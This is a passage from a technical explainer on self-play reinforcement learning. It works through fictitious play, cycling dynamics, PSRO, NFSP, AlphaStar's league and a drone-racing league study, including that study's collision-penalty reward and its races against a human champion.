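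Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update, mainly because of a very low score on one task. In practice, the objective also includes a term for training the critic and sometimes a small bonus for varied actions.

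None of these tasks had an opponent. Clipping discourages one policy from moving too far in a single update, but it doesn't limit how far the opponent moves or where many small updates lead.

### One shared network or two separate learners

A network that plays both sides gets two sets of experience from every game, while two networks that learn separately get one each. The shared network needs observations that look the same from either side. In Singh's game, each agent's observation gives its own position first and marks tiles as its own or its opponent's instead of by colour. The agents start at opposite positions, so a designer who wanted one network to play both sides would also rotate the board and the moves by half a turn for one agent. Otherwise the network would have to learn each tactic twice. In pursuit, rotation can't make the two tasks the same, so the designer either adds an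 input that identifies the network's role or trains two networks.

Singh and Pasumarti and colleagues trained two separate networks. These start from different random weights and can develop different habits, so each may face tactics that it wouldn't have tried itself. A shared network, which plays both sides, faces only its own tactics. If it never tries to overtake on the inside, it never learns to defend against that, and the weakness doesn't show up in any of its games. Two networks that train together can have the same problem if there is a tactic that neither tries.

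Separate learners can also become dependent on each other, as Singh's two agents and the four jointly trained drones of Geles and colleagues did.

### Why a rising win rate may mean nothing

In an early version of Singh's experiment, the agents played only each other. The agent Singh tested won 73.5% of its games against the random player after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the decline didn't show up in the usual training log.

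The two specialised policies can't be a Nash equilibrium of the win-loss game, although Singh describes them as a Nash equilibrium. The rules treat both sides alike, so an equilibrium policy would at least break even against any opponent. The agent lost to the random player more often than it won, and an untrained network, which moves almost at random, would have done better. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, those results alone put the agent's exploitability at about 0.55 or more.

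A high win rate can be just as misleading. In another run, Singh left out the step that scales all observations to the same range. One agent was soon winning 97 to 100% of its recent games against its partner but only 12.6% against the random player, because it had learned to beat one particular opponent.

When both players share a network and have equal roles, the win rate against the current copy is always about 50%, whatever the network learns. Many developers therefore compare each version with the one before. But each version can keep beating the previous one forever without any progress, as when a player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

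### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

In rock-paper-scissors, if each training pass finds the best response to the latest version of the policy, a policy that starts with rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. It returns to its starting point after three passes, even though each version beat the previous one in every game.

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1949, replaces the latest opponent with the average of all its past moves. Suppose that both players open with rock and that a player keeps its current move when another is equally good. Both players then always make the same move. To choose it, a player scores each option against the opponent's record:

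- rock: scissors played so far minus papers played so far
- paper: rocks minus scissors
- scissors: papers minus rocks

After one rock, paper has the highest score, so both players switch to paper. They play it three times, until scissors scores 2 and paper only 1. Then they play scissors six times, rock nine times, paper twelve times, and so on. At the end of each run, the averages are:

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
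|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 19 | 53% | 16% | 32% | 0.21 |
| 31 | 32% | 48% | 19% | 0.16 |
| 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 64 | 44% | 23% | 33% | 0.11 |

After 15,151 rounds, each share is within one percentage point of a third. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, the score that each player's average guarantees approaches the value of the game. The exploitability of the averages therefore shrinks to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, only the even mixture has zero exploitability, so the shares must approach one third each.

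The moves themselves never settle. By round 15,151, the players have just made the same move 300 times in a row, and an opponent who knew that move would win every time. A developer who keeps only the newest network may therefore have a very exploitable player, even if the average of all its versions is nearly perfect. Using the average means storing the old versions and picking one at random for each game, or training another network to imitate the mixture.

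The averages can also improve very slowly. In this example, halving the exploitability takes about four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds in general, but Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten moves in which halving takes about eight times as many. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that this factor can be arbitrarily large. In their game with 76 moves, it is about 256. The researchers designed these games to be slow, so the averages may well improve faster in other games. However, the players in these games compute exact best responses, whereas PPO only approximates them.

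Robinson's theorem doesn't cover general-sum games such as the drone race. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) cites Lloyd Shapley's 1963 example of a general-sum game with three moves in which fictitious play never converges.

### Circling in small steps

PPO changes a policy gradually instead of jumping from rock to paper, but small steps can also lead in circles. Suppose player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 chooses a number y. Player 1 receives xy and player 2 receives −xy. In a chase, x could be how far left the pursuer leans, and y how far left the evader leans. The pursuer gains when both lean the same way, and the evader gains when they lean in opposite directions. The only point where neither player can gain by changing its own number is x = y = 0.

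Both players now repeatedly move a little in the direction that improves their own payoff. Player 1's payoff rises by y for each unit of x, and player 2's falls by x for each unit of y. With a step size of η, the update is:

x_new = x + ηy

y_new = y − ηx

The squared distance from the equilibrium then becomes:

x_new² + y_new² = (x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The xy terms cancel, so the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. If η is 0.1, the factor is about 1.005, and after 100 steps the players are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. They also circle the equilibrium once every 63 steps. A smaller η slows the outward drift but never reverses it. If the players take turns, so that player 2 responds to the new x, the quantity x² + ηxy + y² stays constant and they keep circling on the same loop.

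The same calculation applies to a single network that trains against copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a "disc game" in which each policy is a point (v₁, v₂) on a disc and scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against a policy at (w₁, w₂). Three points a third of a turn apart behave like rock, paper and scissors. If a policy takes a small step to improve its score against a frozen copy of itself, v₁ and v₂ change exactly as x and y do above. Each new version beats the previous one. With η = 0.1, the first 31 also beat the original, but the 32nd loses to it. The policy at the centre of the disc never loses, but each training step moves the network further from it.

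In the xy game, the average reward goes up and down around zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that you can't tell this circling from convergence by looking at any single number in a standard training log.

### Transitive and cyclic strength

Most contests are partly *transitive* and partly *cyclic*. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between policies is the sum of these two parts. In the transitive part, each policy has a rating, and its score against another policy is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic part, each policy's scores against all possible opponents average zero, so an advantage over some opponents comes with a disadvantage against others.

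Take three policies, A, B and C, with ratings of 2, 1 and 0. Now add a cyclic part of size c, which favours A over B, B over C, and C over A:

| Match | Rating difference | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| B against C | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| C against A | −2 | −1 | +1 |

If c is 1, A is the best of the three. If c is 3, their ratings are the same, but they form a circle in which each policy beats one of the others and loses to the other. Self-play assumes that a policy that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. That assumption is safe only if the cyclic part is small.

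A developer can separate the transitive part of the results from the cyclic part after playing all the policies against each other. A policy's rating is its average score against the whole group, counting 0 against itself, and anything the rating differences don't explain is cyclic. Many training programs report an Elo rating, the system used in chess. Hugging Face recommends it over cumulative reward because the reward depends on the opponent's strength. But an Elo rating is a single number per player, so it can't represent a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors, where all three moves would have the same rating.

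The theorem doesn't give the size of the cyclic part in a particular game, and a small group of policies may not reveal it. With only rock and paper, for example, paper ranks above rock, and the cycle appears only when scissors is added. Balduzzi and colleagues tested two games about dividing resources that are known to be strongly cyclic, so their experiments don't show how common the problem is. Self-play did worst in both games when they judged it by its final policy alone. When they kept all its past versions, it slightly beat two of the three other methods in one game but still did worst in the other.

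Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the variety of policies that beat each other in circles. Beginners and average players can win or lose in many ways, so the middle is wide. At the highest skill levels, few styles remain and skill decides most games. If this is right, training runs into the most circles early on and fewer as the policy improves.

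Their argument includes a proof that very long circles exist. In Go, players could use their first stones as a code to identify themselves to each other, and then win or lose on purpose according to a fixed table. This allows a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, each of which beats the next. However, nobody plays like that, and the proof doesn't show that training would encounter such policies.

Their experiments are more relevant to training. For games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, they collected about 1,000 computer players of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. As expected, cycles in which players beat one another were most common at middling strength. They then simulated training with a pool of players, repeatedly replacing the oldest with the weakest available player that beat the pool on average. Small pools went in circles, but almost all pools above a critical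 size reached the strongest player.

An engineer can't calculate this critical size in advance, because that would require searching the entire game. The 1,000 players are also a tiny sample, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ different strategies. Not every game has this shape. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, the top gets wider with skill, and in the disc game, pools of every size went in circles. The "real world games" of the title are games that people play, such as Go and StarCraft, so a drone race or a boxing match between robots may have a different shape. The theory covers only two-player zero-sum games with deterministic outcomes.

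### Other failures and their signs

**Forgetting** means that the policy loses to old checkpoints it used to beat, while its results against recent ones look normal. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton game, used mostly recent opponents at first, and progress levelled off after about 3 million time steps. Its developers suspected the policy had specialised in a narrow style, and switched to a wider range of old versions. Older opponents aren't always worth the training time, though. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that PPO played the card game slightly better when trained against its current self than against old checkpoints, winning 43.5% of games instead of 40.6% against the best scripted player. The training runs were short, and the researchers think variety might help more in longer ones.

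When two networks learn separately, one may become so strong that the other always loses. Both then learn little, because the result is almost the same whatever either does. In the Elo model, the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. At a win rate of 99%, it is about 25 times weaker than at 50%. In the training log, one side's win rate stays near 100% and both sides' advantage estimates shrink towards zero. In games with unequal roles, however, a lopsided result may be correct. A pursuer in a small arena might catch even a perfect evader most of the time. Both sides are still learning if they keep improving against frozen opponents.

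**Premature convergence.** The policy settles on one way of playing before it has tried enough others. *DiffFP* (2025), which applies fictitious play to continuous control, notes that this can happen even in transitive games, because training gets stuck in a mediocre solution or the network can't represent a better one. *Entropy* is a useful measure. It is high when the policy spreads its choices across many actions and zero when it always does the same thing. For the five actions in Singh's game, it starts at ln 5, or about 1.61. Entropy also falls in successful training, so a warning sign is an early, steep fall while results against frozen opponents don't improve. For a drone's continuous commands, the equivalent is a rapid drop in random variation. If the game requires mixing actions at random, as rock-paper-scissors does, an opponent can exploit a policy with no randomness left, even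 if it plays well otherwise.

**Collusion in general-sum games.** Two policies may learn not to compete if both earn more that way. This requires no communication or intent, since each only has to learn to rely on predictable behaviour in the other that raises its own return. Singh calls the tile game zero-sum, but each agent earns 0.5 points for every tile it locks, and the winner gains only 1 point at the end. Two agents that each locked half the board without competing would collect 25 points apiece from the locks alone. The total of the two returns can't rise in a zero-sum game. In a general-sum game, a rising total together with less contact, fewer lead changes or longer games is a reason to watch recordings. The total can also rise for good reasons, such as both drones no longer crashing. Pairing each policy with a partner from another training run helps to tell these cases apart, because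 collusion usually fails with an unfamiliar partner.

### What to record

A training log should include results against opponents that don't change. A developer can freeze checkpoints at regular intervals and test new versions against all of them, along with a few scripted or random players that are never used in training. In Singh's experiment, occasional games against a random player revealed the collapse. Singh fixed it by replacing the partner with a random player in a fifth of the training games, so the final win rate of 77.1% no longer measures performance against an unfamiliar opponent.

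The next step is a *cross-play matrix*, a table of win rates for every policy against every other. If the policies are checkpoints from a run that has made steady progress, each one beats nearly all the older ones, whereas in a cyclic run, newer checkpoints lose to some much older ones. To decide whether a run has improved steadily or cycled, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends α-rank, which ranks policies by how they would fare in simulated evolution.

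Each entry in the win-rate table needs enough games for a reliable estimate. *VGC-Bench* (2025), which compares programs for competitive Pokémon battles, used 100 games per entry. With that many games, a measured win rate of 50% could easily mean a true win rate of 40% or 60%. A run with 55 checkpoints has 1,485 pairs, so playing 100 games per pair takes 148,500 games. It also has 26,235 possible groups of three, and some of these will look like circles by chance. A developer should therefore look for circles in which every win rate is clearly above 50%, and replay those matches with new random starting conditions. Even a ranking without circles covers only the policies in the table. Finding weaknesses that none of them exploits requires an opponent trained for that purpose.

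It also helps to record how each game ended, because a win rate doesn't show whether the policy outflew its opponent or the opponent crashed on its own. Many of the simulated boxers with direct joint control seem to have failed on their own.

Finally, the developer should repeat the training run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and all other chance events. In self-play, early chance events affect which opponents the policy meets later, so runs can diverge widely. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), a study of a Chinese card game, treats uncertainty about one checkpoint separately from variation between training runs. Playing more test games reduces only the uncertainty about the checkpoint. Singh's ten runs had identical settings, yet their win rates against the random player ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, so a developer who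 had trained only once could have reported either figure.

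## Choosing the opponents to train against

Every self-play system needs a rule for choosing the opponent in the next training game. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that several well-known methods differ only in this rule. Each method keeps a pool of policies and gives each policy a probability of being the opponent. If the learner always plays its latest copy, that copy has a probability of 1. Fictitious self-play gives all past versions the same probability. More elaborate methods calculate the probabilities from game results, or add policies trained in other ways.

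| Opponents | Extra cost | Guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | None | None |
| All past versions, equally often (fictitious self-play) | Storage, and many games against weak opponents | The average of all versions approaches an equilibrium if each new version is a best response to that average |
| A calculated mixture of earlier best responses (policy-space response oracles, PSRO) | A full training run and many test games in every round | The mixture reaches an equilibrium if all calculations and best responses are exact |
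| A league | Several learners at once, or a set of policies trained beforehand | None proved |

A race between four drones has more than two players and isn't zero-sum, so the case for varied opponents there rests on experiments.

### The latest copy and past versions

The latest copy is always as strong as the learner and needs no storage, but training against it can go in circles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured what past versions add. They were developing AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for a video game in which two players each build an economy and an army while seeing only part of what the other does. They compared four rules in a simplified setting, with one map and one pairing of factions:

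| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest to beat | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copy, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent that trained only against its latest copy became strong but forgot how to beat some of its old versions. The agent that trained against all past versions equally often forgot less but was much weaker. Vinyals and colleagues explain that this second agent wasted many games on opponents it almost always beat. Mixing the latest copy with difficult past versions produced the strongest agent and the least forgetting.

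The guarantee of fictitious self-play covers only the average of all versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) trained a network to imitate that average. In this method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), every agent has two networks. The best-response network estimates the value of each action from recent games and learns to beat the opponents' average behaviour. The average network learns to imitate everything the best-response network has done so far. Its training data come from a memory of limited size that keeps early and recent choices with equal probability, so the imitation doesn't drift towards the latest tactics.

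In each game, the agent has a 10% chance of using its best-response network and otherwise uses its average network. Only games played with the best-response network add examples to the average network's memory. If agents always used their average networks, they would have no new best-response behaviour to imitate.

Heinrich and Silver tested neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards, where it approached an equilibrium. Training diverged when the average network's memory held only recent choices, and progress stalled when they raised the share of games played with the best-response policy from 10% to 50%. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, NFSP came close to the best programs of the time, which relied on expert knowledge of poker.

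The method can't be applied directly to drones, because the best-response network has to score every possible action and a drone's commands are continuous. Averaging is also riskier in flight. If past versions avoided an opponent by swerving left or right equally often, a network that learned only the average command would fly straight ahead.

### Policy-space response oracles

PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, adds one policy per player in each round and uses the results so far to decide which opponents matter:

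1. Start with one random policy for each player.
2. Play every combination of policies in the pool and record the average scores in a payoff table.
3. Calculate a mixture for each player from the table. The mixture gives each policy a probability, and it can be a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which players may only choose policies from the pool.
4. Freeze the mixtures. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn at random from the other players' mixtures.
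5. Add the new policies to the pool and return to step 2. Stop when new policies gain almost nothing against the mixtures.

In rock-paper-scissors, with exact best responses and both players starting with rock, the procedure takes three rounds:

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | nothing gains |

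Fictitious play needed 15,151 rounds to bring each share to within one percentage point of a third. PSRO reaches exactly a third because it recalculates the whole mixture instead of adding to an average. However, it first had to collect every move in the game, and the pool may have to grow very large in a game that requires many different tactics. Each addition to the pool requires a complete training run, so if a drone policy takes a day to train, a hundred rounds take more than three months.

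*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games in which the algorithm needs exponentially many rounds. In one, each player picks a whole number between 0 and some maximum. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. Perfect play is to pick the maximum, but the best response to a pool is never more than one above the pool's highest number, so that number rises by at most one per round. If players enter their number as 20 binary digits, there are over a million numbers to choose from, and reaching the maximum from a random start takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. Such games are artificial, and Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice the method tends to produce strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

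The payoff table also grows quickly with the number of players. With 20 policies for each of four players, it has 20⁴, or 160,000, entries. If all four players have the same role, as in a drone race, the order doesn't matter and 8,855 combinations remain, each of which needs many test races.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that PSRO converges to a Nash equilibrium if the equilibria of the payoff table and the best responses are both exact. Reinforcement learning provides only approximate best responses. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates exact best responses when it compares ways of choosing the mixture, so that noise from training can't affect the result. This is feasible only in games small enough to search completely. The guarantees of equilibrium-based PSRO also don't hold outside two-player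 zero-sum games, according to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019). A general-sum game can have several equilibria, and a policy that does well in one of them may do badly against opponents who play another. Lanctot and colleagues try to reduce such specialisation by giving every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

Lanctot and colleagues found that training against a varied pool can make agents less dependent on the partner they trained with. They tested this in laser tag, played by two agents in a small maze, where an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. They first trained pairs of agents that learned only from each other, and then swapped partners between identical training runs. On three maps, the two players' combined score fell by 34%, 63% and 72%. With a parallel variant of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of levels at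 the same time, it fell by only 5.5%, 8.2% and 15% when ten levels were used. On the hardest map, five levels did almost as well as ten, with a loss of 15.6%, while the loss with three levels was 24.6%. In a game about collecting apples, where the players hardly affect each other, swapping partners made almost no difference even without PSRO.

Lanctot and colleagues also compared PSRO with NFSP in Leduc poker. PSRO improved faster at first, but NFSP ended up less exploitable. PSRO still won more from fixed, weaker opponents, perhaps because its policies had trained to exploit opponents' flaws. A developer may therefore prefer NFSP if the policy will face determined attackers, and PSRO if it will face ordinary opponents.

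### When simple self-play is enough

A well-tuned learner that plays only itself may do just as well in some games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, such as a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. For each game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds, then trained the best five settings again with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs. The games are large for such comparisons, with millions of situations that a player can face, but the researchers could still calculate exploitability exactly. Neither NFSP nor PSRO beat PPO and two similar algorithms that trained by simple self-play, and PSRO did poorly in three of the five games.

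This seems to contradict the calculation in which two players who take small steps spiral away from the equilibrium. The likely explanation is the *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping choices random, which was larger in these experiments than is usual for single agents. Its effect is easy to see in the game where player 1 receives xy and player 2 receives −xy. Suppose each player also pays a small penalty for moving away from zero, αx²/2 for player 1 and αy²/2 for player 2. The updates become:

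x_new = x + η(y − αx)

y_new = y − η(x + αy)

The squared distance from the equilibrium is then multiplied by (1 − ηα)² + η² at every step. With η = 0.1 and no penalty, the players were 1.64 times as far away after 100 steps. With α = 0.1, the factor is 0.9901, and after 100 steps they are at 0.61 times their original distance. Even a small penalty makes the players spiral inward instead of outward. In this game it pulls them exactly towards the equilibrium, but in most games it doesn't, so training settles slightly to one side.

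Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, four of the five games resemble each other, and early experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving past the 10-million-step limit. A fixed limit probably hurts PSRO most, because it has to divide its steps among many training runs. The games also have two players and a few discrete moves, so they don't show how the methods compare in a four-drone race. Still, PPO with a well-chosen entropy bonus is easy to try, and a developer should check that a more complicated method beats it.

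### AlphaStar's league

PSRO finishes one best response before it starts the next. In AlphaStar's league, twelve agents trained at the same time and regularly added frozen copies of themselves, called players, to a shared pool. The agents had three roles, which differed in whom they played and when they started over:

| Role | Opponents | Adds a copy to the league | Starts over |
|---|---|---|---|
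| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or sometimes their older versions if it wins less than 20% of games | After beating all main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | Every time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | With a probability of 25% |

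DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft's three factions. It compared the exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone (DeepMind, 2019). A main exploiter can use a trick that would fail against most opponents, as long as it works against the current main agent, which then has to learn a defence.

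When agents played past players, the league favoured the ones they found difficult. If x is the learner's probability of beating an opponent, Vinyals and colleagues give that opponent the weight:

weight = (1 − x)ᵖ

The chance of meeting an opponent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose a learner beats three old players 95%, 70% and 30% of the time. With p = 2, it meets them in 0.4%, 15% and 84% of games. The learner therefore trains often against a rare but effective trick, whereas fictitious self-play would pick the player that uses it no more often than any of hundreds of others. However, a learner may waste games on opponents far too strong for it. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league used the weight x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. With this weight,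 the learner would meet the same three players in 10%, 45% and 45% of games.

In the simplified setting, the main agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540 on their own, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds of exploiter. Across the same three setups, a measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% to 62%.

The full league trained twelve agents, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days. Together they used about 46 years of computing on a single chip, and the league grew to almost 900 players. All agents started by imitating human players from a collection of 971,000 recorded games, and they were still penalised afterwards for straying too far from human play. Without any human data, an agent in the simplified setting reached a rating of only 149. A developer of a new kind of drone contest has no such collection, so they can't use human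 games to add variety as AlphaStar did.

AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these anonymous games don't measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Garisto (2019) quoted Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, who thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

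### A league for drone racing

Geles and colleagues adapted the league to a much smaller budget. Only one policy learns. Its opponents are its own past checkpoints in 75% of cases and come from a fixed set of 20 policies in the other 25%. Four of these 20 trained alone and fly as fast as possible without observing other drones. The other 16 are snapshots from different stages of a run in which four drones trained together. The first group provides reckless opponents, and the second provides a variety of racing lines. Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, none of these opponents adapts to the learner, so none searches for its weaknesses.

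With K saved checkpoints, numbered from the oldest (1) to the newest (K), the chance of picking checkpoint k from the learner's own history is:

P(k) = k^0.9 / (1^0.9 + 2^0.9 + … + K^0.9)

By the end of training, K is about 55. The newest checkpoint then has a weight of 55^0.9, or about 36.8, the oldest has a weight of 1, and all the weights add up to about 1,085:

| Checkpoints | Chance under this rule | Chance if all were equally likely |
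|---|---|---|
| Newest | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Oldest | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| Newest ten together | 31% | 18% |
| Oldest ten together | 4% | 18% |

The rule mostly removes the weakest opponents. The newest checkpoint appears less than twice as often as it would under fictitious self-play and accounts for about 2.5% of choices across both pools. If training picks the 20 league policies equally often, each accounts for 1.25%, 18 times the oldest checkpoint's share. The rule considers only a checkpoint's age, so unlike AlphaStar's league, it gives no extra games to an old version that still beats the learner.

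Each pass through the training loop collects 250 time steps from each of 144 simulated races, or 36,000 steps of the learner's experience. After 5,500 passes, the learner has about 200 million steps, which is 1,100 hours of simulated flight at 50 steps a second. The run takes about 27 hours on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. That excludes the time needed to train the league policies beforehand, including the solo drones and the group of four.

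The simulator also models downwash, the air that drones push down, so opponents in this league physically disturb each other's flight. It releases virtual particles beneath each rotor and calculates the wind from their movement. To test whether training with downwash matters, Geles and colleagues flew two drones in circles, one half a metre above the other. When the lower drone's policy had trained with simulated downwash, the drone sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air. Without that training, its altitude became less steady and it didn't avoid the wake.

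### Five training methods compared

Geles and colleagues compared league training with four alternatives. They pooled four policies from each method, drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones from the pool, and raced each line-up from 64 sets of starting positions. That gave 64,000 simulated three-lap races. *Race completion* is the share of the 21 gates that a drone passes before it crashes or finishes.

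| Training method | Average lap | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, for speed | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races |
| Four drones together | 5.02 s | Fewer crashes, but still unreliable against unfamiliar opponents |
| Own past checkpoints | 5.06 s | About 80% race completion |
| League | 4.96 s | Highest race completion |

Most crashes with the fifth method, league training with a plain list of opponents as input, were into gates. Most crashes with the other methods were collisions with opponents.

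Training against the league made the policy both faster and safer than training against past checkpoints alone. Speed and safety usually conflict, so this is good evidence that the policy learned something useful from the extra opponents. However, the test favoured the league-trained policy, because the pool contained solo policies and policies from a group of four, and it had practised against both kinds. The races show that it copes with new combinations of such opponents, but they are weaker evidence about an entirely different kind of opponent.

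In another test, each policy raced copies of itself. The drones that had trained together had adapted to their particular partners, and their race completion with four copies was only about 60%. Policies trained against past checkpoints and those from the league both achieved about 90%. The 20 additional opponents therefore made little difference in races between four copies, but they helped in mixed races and larger fields.

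The league-trained policy completed only 56% of the race with eight drones, or about 12 of the 21 gates. It had never trained with more than four drones. Averaged over field sizes from one to eight, 23% of its flights ended in a crash, compared with 78% for solo policies. The claim that league training cuts collisions by more than half is based on this comparison. But the solo policies couldn't observe other drones, so almost any training with opponents should have improved on them.

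### The races against a champion

The policy's real flights included races with up to four drones, some of them against Marvin Schaepper, the Swiss champion:

| Race | Policy: flights | Policy: race completion | Schaepper: flights | Schaepper: race completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 13 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Two autonomous drones | 6 | 100% | – | – |
| Three autonomous drones | 9 | 100% | – | – |
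| Four autonomous drones | 12 | 91% | – | – |
| One autonomous drone and Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53% |
| Three autonomous drones and Schaepper | 12 | 92% | 4 | 58% |

Each drone in a race counts as one flight, so the 12 flights with four autonomous drones come from only three races. The drones missed 23 of the 252 gates in these flights. A drone can miss at most 21 gates in one flight, so at least two flights ended in a crash. In one of the four races between Schaepper and three autonomous drones, two of the autonomous drones collided with each other and he finished second. He and an autonomous drone touched once in the five one-on-one races, so the true contact rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%.

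Schaepper is an excellent pilot who knew the track and had two hours of practice. When he crossed the first gate already at speed, his best lap took 5.19 seconds, 0.09 seconds longer than the policy's. From a standing start, his best first lap took 6.63 seconds, against 5.54 for the policy. He preferred to take off from a podium, while the autonomous drones started from a hover. He said that pilots who fall behind early take greater risks to catch up. The races therefore mostly show how he flies after falling behind at the start. They give little evidence of how the policy flies when a person is ahead of it or beside it.

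The two sides also had different information. Forty-two cameras around the room measured the position and velocity of every drone up to 400 times a second, and the policy received these measurements even for drones behind it. Schaepper had only the view from his drone's camera. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that the policy depends on this tracking system and suggest using cameras on the drones next, which would put some opponents out of view. Training included measurement errors and sometimes removed opponents from the policy's observations, which prepared it somewhat for this change, but the real races didn't test how well it would cope.

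### Is it safe without explicit constraints?

Geles and colleagues suggest that policies can learn safe behaviour through self-play "without explicit safety constraints". Whether that is true depends on what counts as a constraint. The reward at each time step is:

reward = progress − 0.005 × rotation rate − proximity penalty + 0.01 × (N − rank + 1)/N

Progress is the distance gained towards the next gate in metres, and N is the number of drones. The proximity penalty applies when the nearest drone is less than 0.2 metres away. If s is that distance and v is the learner's speed in metres per second:

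proximity penalty = (0.01v + 1) × exp(−7 × (s − 0.1)/0.1)

At 15 metres per second, a drone gains 0.3 points of progress per time step. The proximity penalty is 0.03 points at a distance of 15 centimetres, but at 12 centimetres it is 0.28, which cancels almost all the progress. Hitting another drone at this speed subtracts a further 1.15 points and usually ends the race. After a random 10% of collisions, the race continues in the simulator, because real drones sometimes survive a touch.

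The policy avoids collisions mainly because a crashed drone can't keep racing, and less because of the collision penalty. With a discount factor of 0.985, future progress at 0.3 points per step adds up to 0.3/(1 − 0.985), or 20 points. A policy that crashes therefore loses about 21 points, 20 from lost progress and about 1 from the penalty. Near the finish, there is less progress left to lose, so the deterrent is weaker.

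The reward thus explicitly penalizes flying too close to other drones and colliding with them. The system has no hard limit, such as a runtime safety filter that would override a dangerous command, so the policy can fly arbitrarily close to another drone if the expected progress outweighs the penalty. Geles and colleagues varied the coefficient in front of v, which is 0.01 in the formula. Even with that coefficient at zero, the "+ 1" leaves most of the penalty in place. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how safely the policy would fly if opponents were the only reason to keep its distance.

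The choice of opponents also matters. The drones that trained together could observe each other and avoided their partners, but they crashed far more often with unfamiliar drones. They probably had the same reward, in which case the penalty alone wasn't enough to prevent this. Geles and colleagues also examined the league-trained policy's critic, which predicts less reward in the space just ahead of other drones, along their expected paths. This suggests that the critic learned to anticipate collisions, although it doesn't fly the drone.

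Geles and colleagues expect the approach to extend to warehouses and urban air traffic. A policy that completes about 90% of the distance against three copies of itself is a strong racer, but an operator of drones above a street would need a far lower crash rate and evidence from many more flights than the nine races this policy flew with one person.

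## Training against disturbances and designed environments

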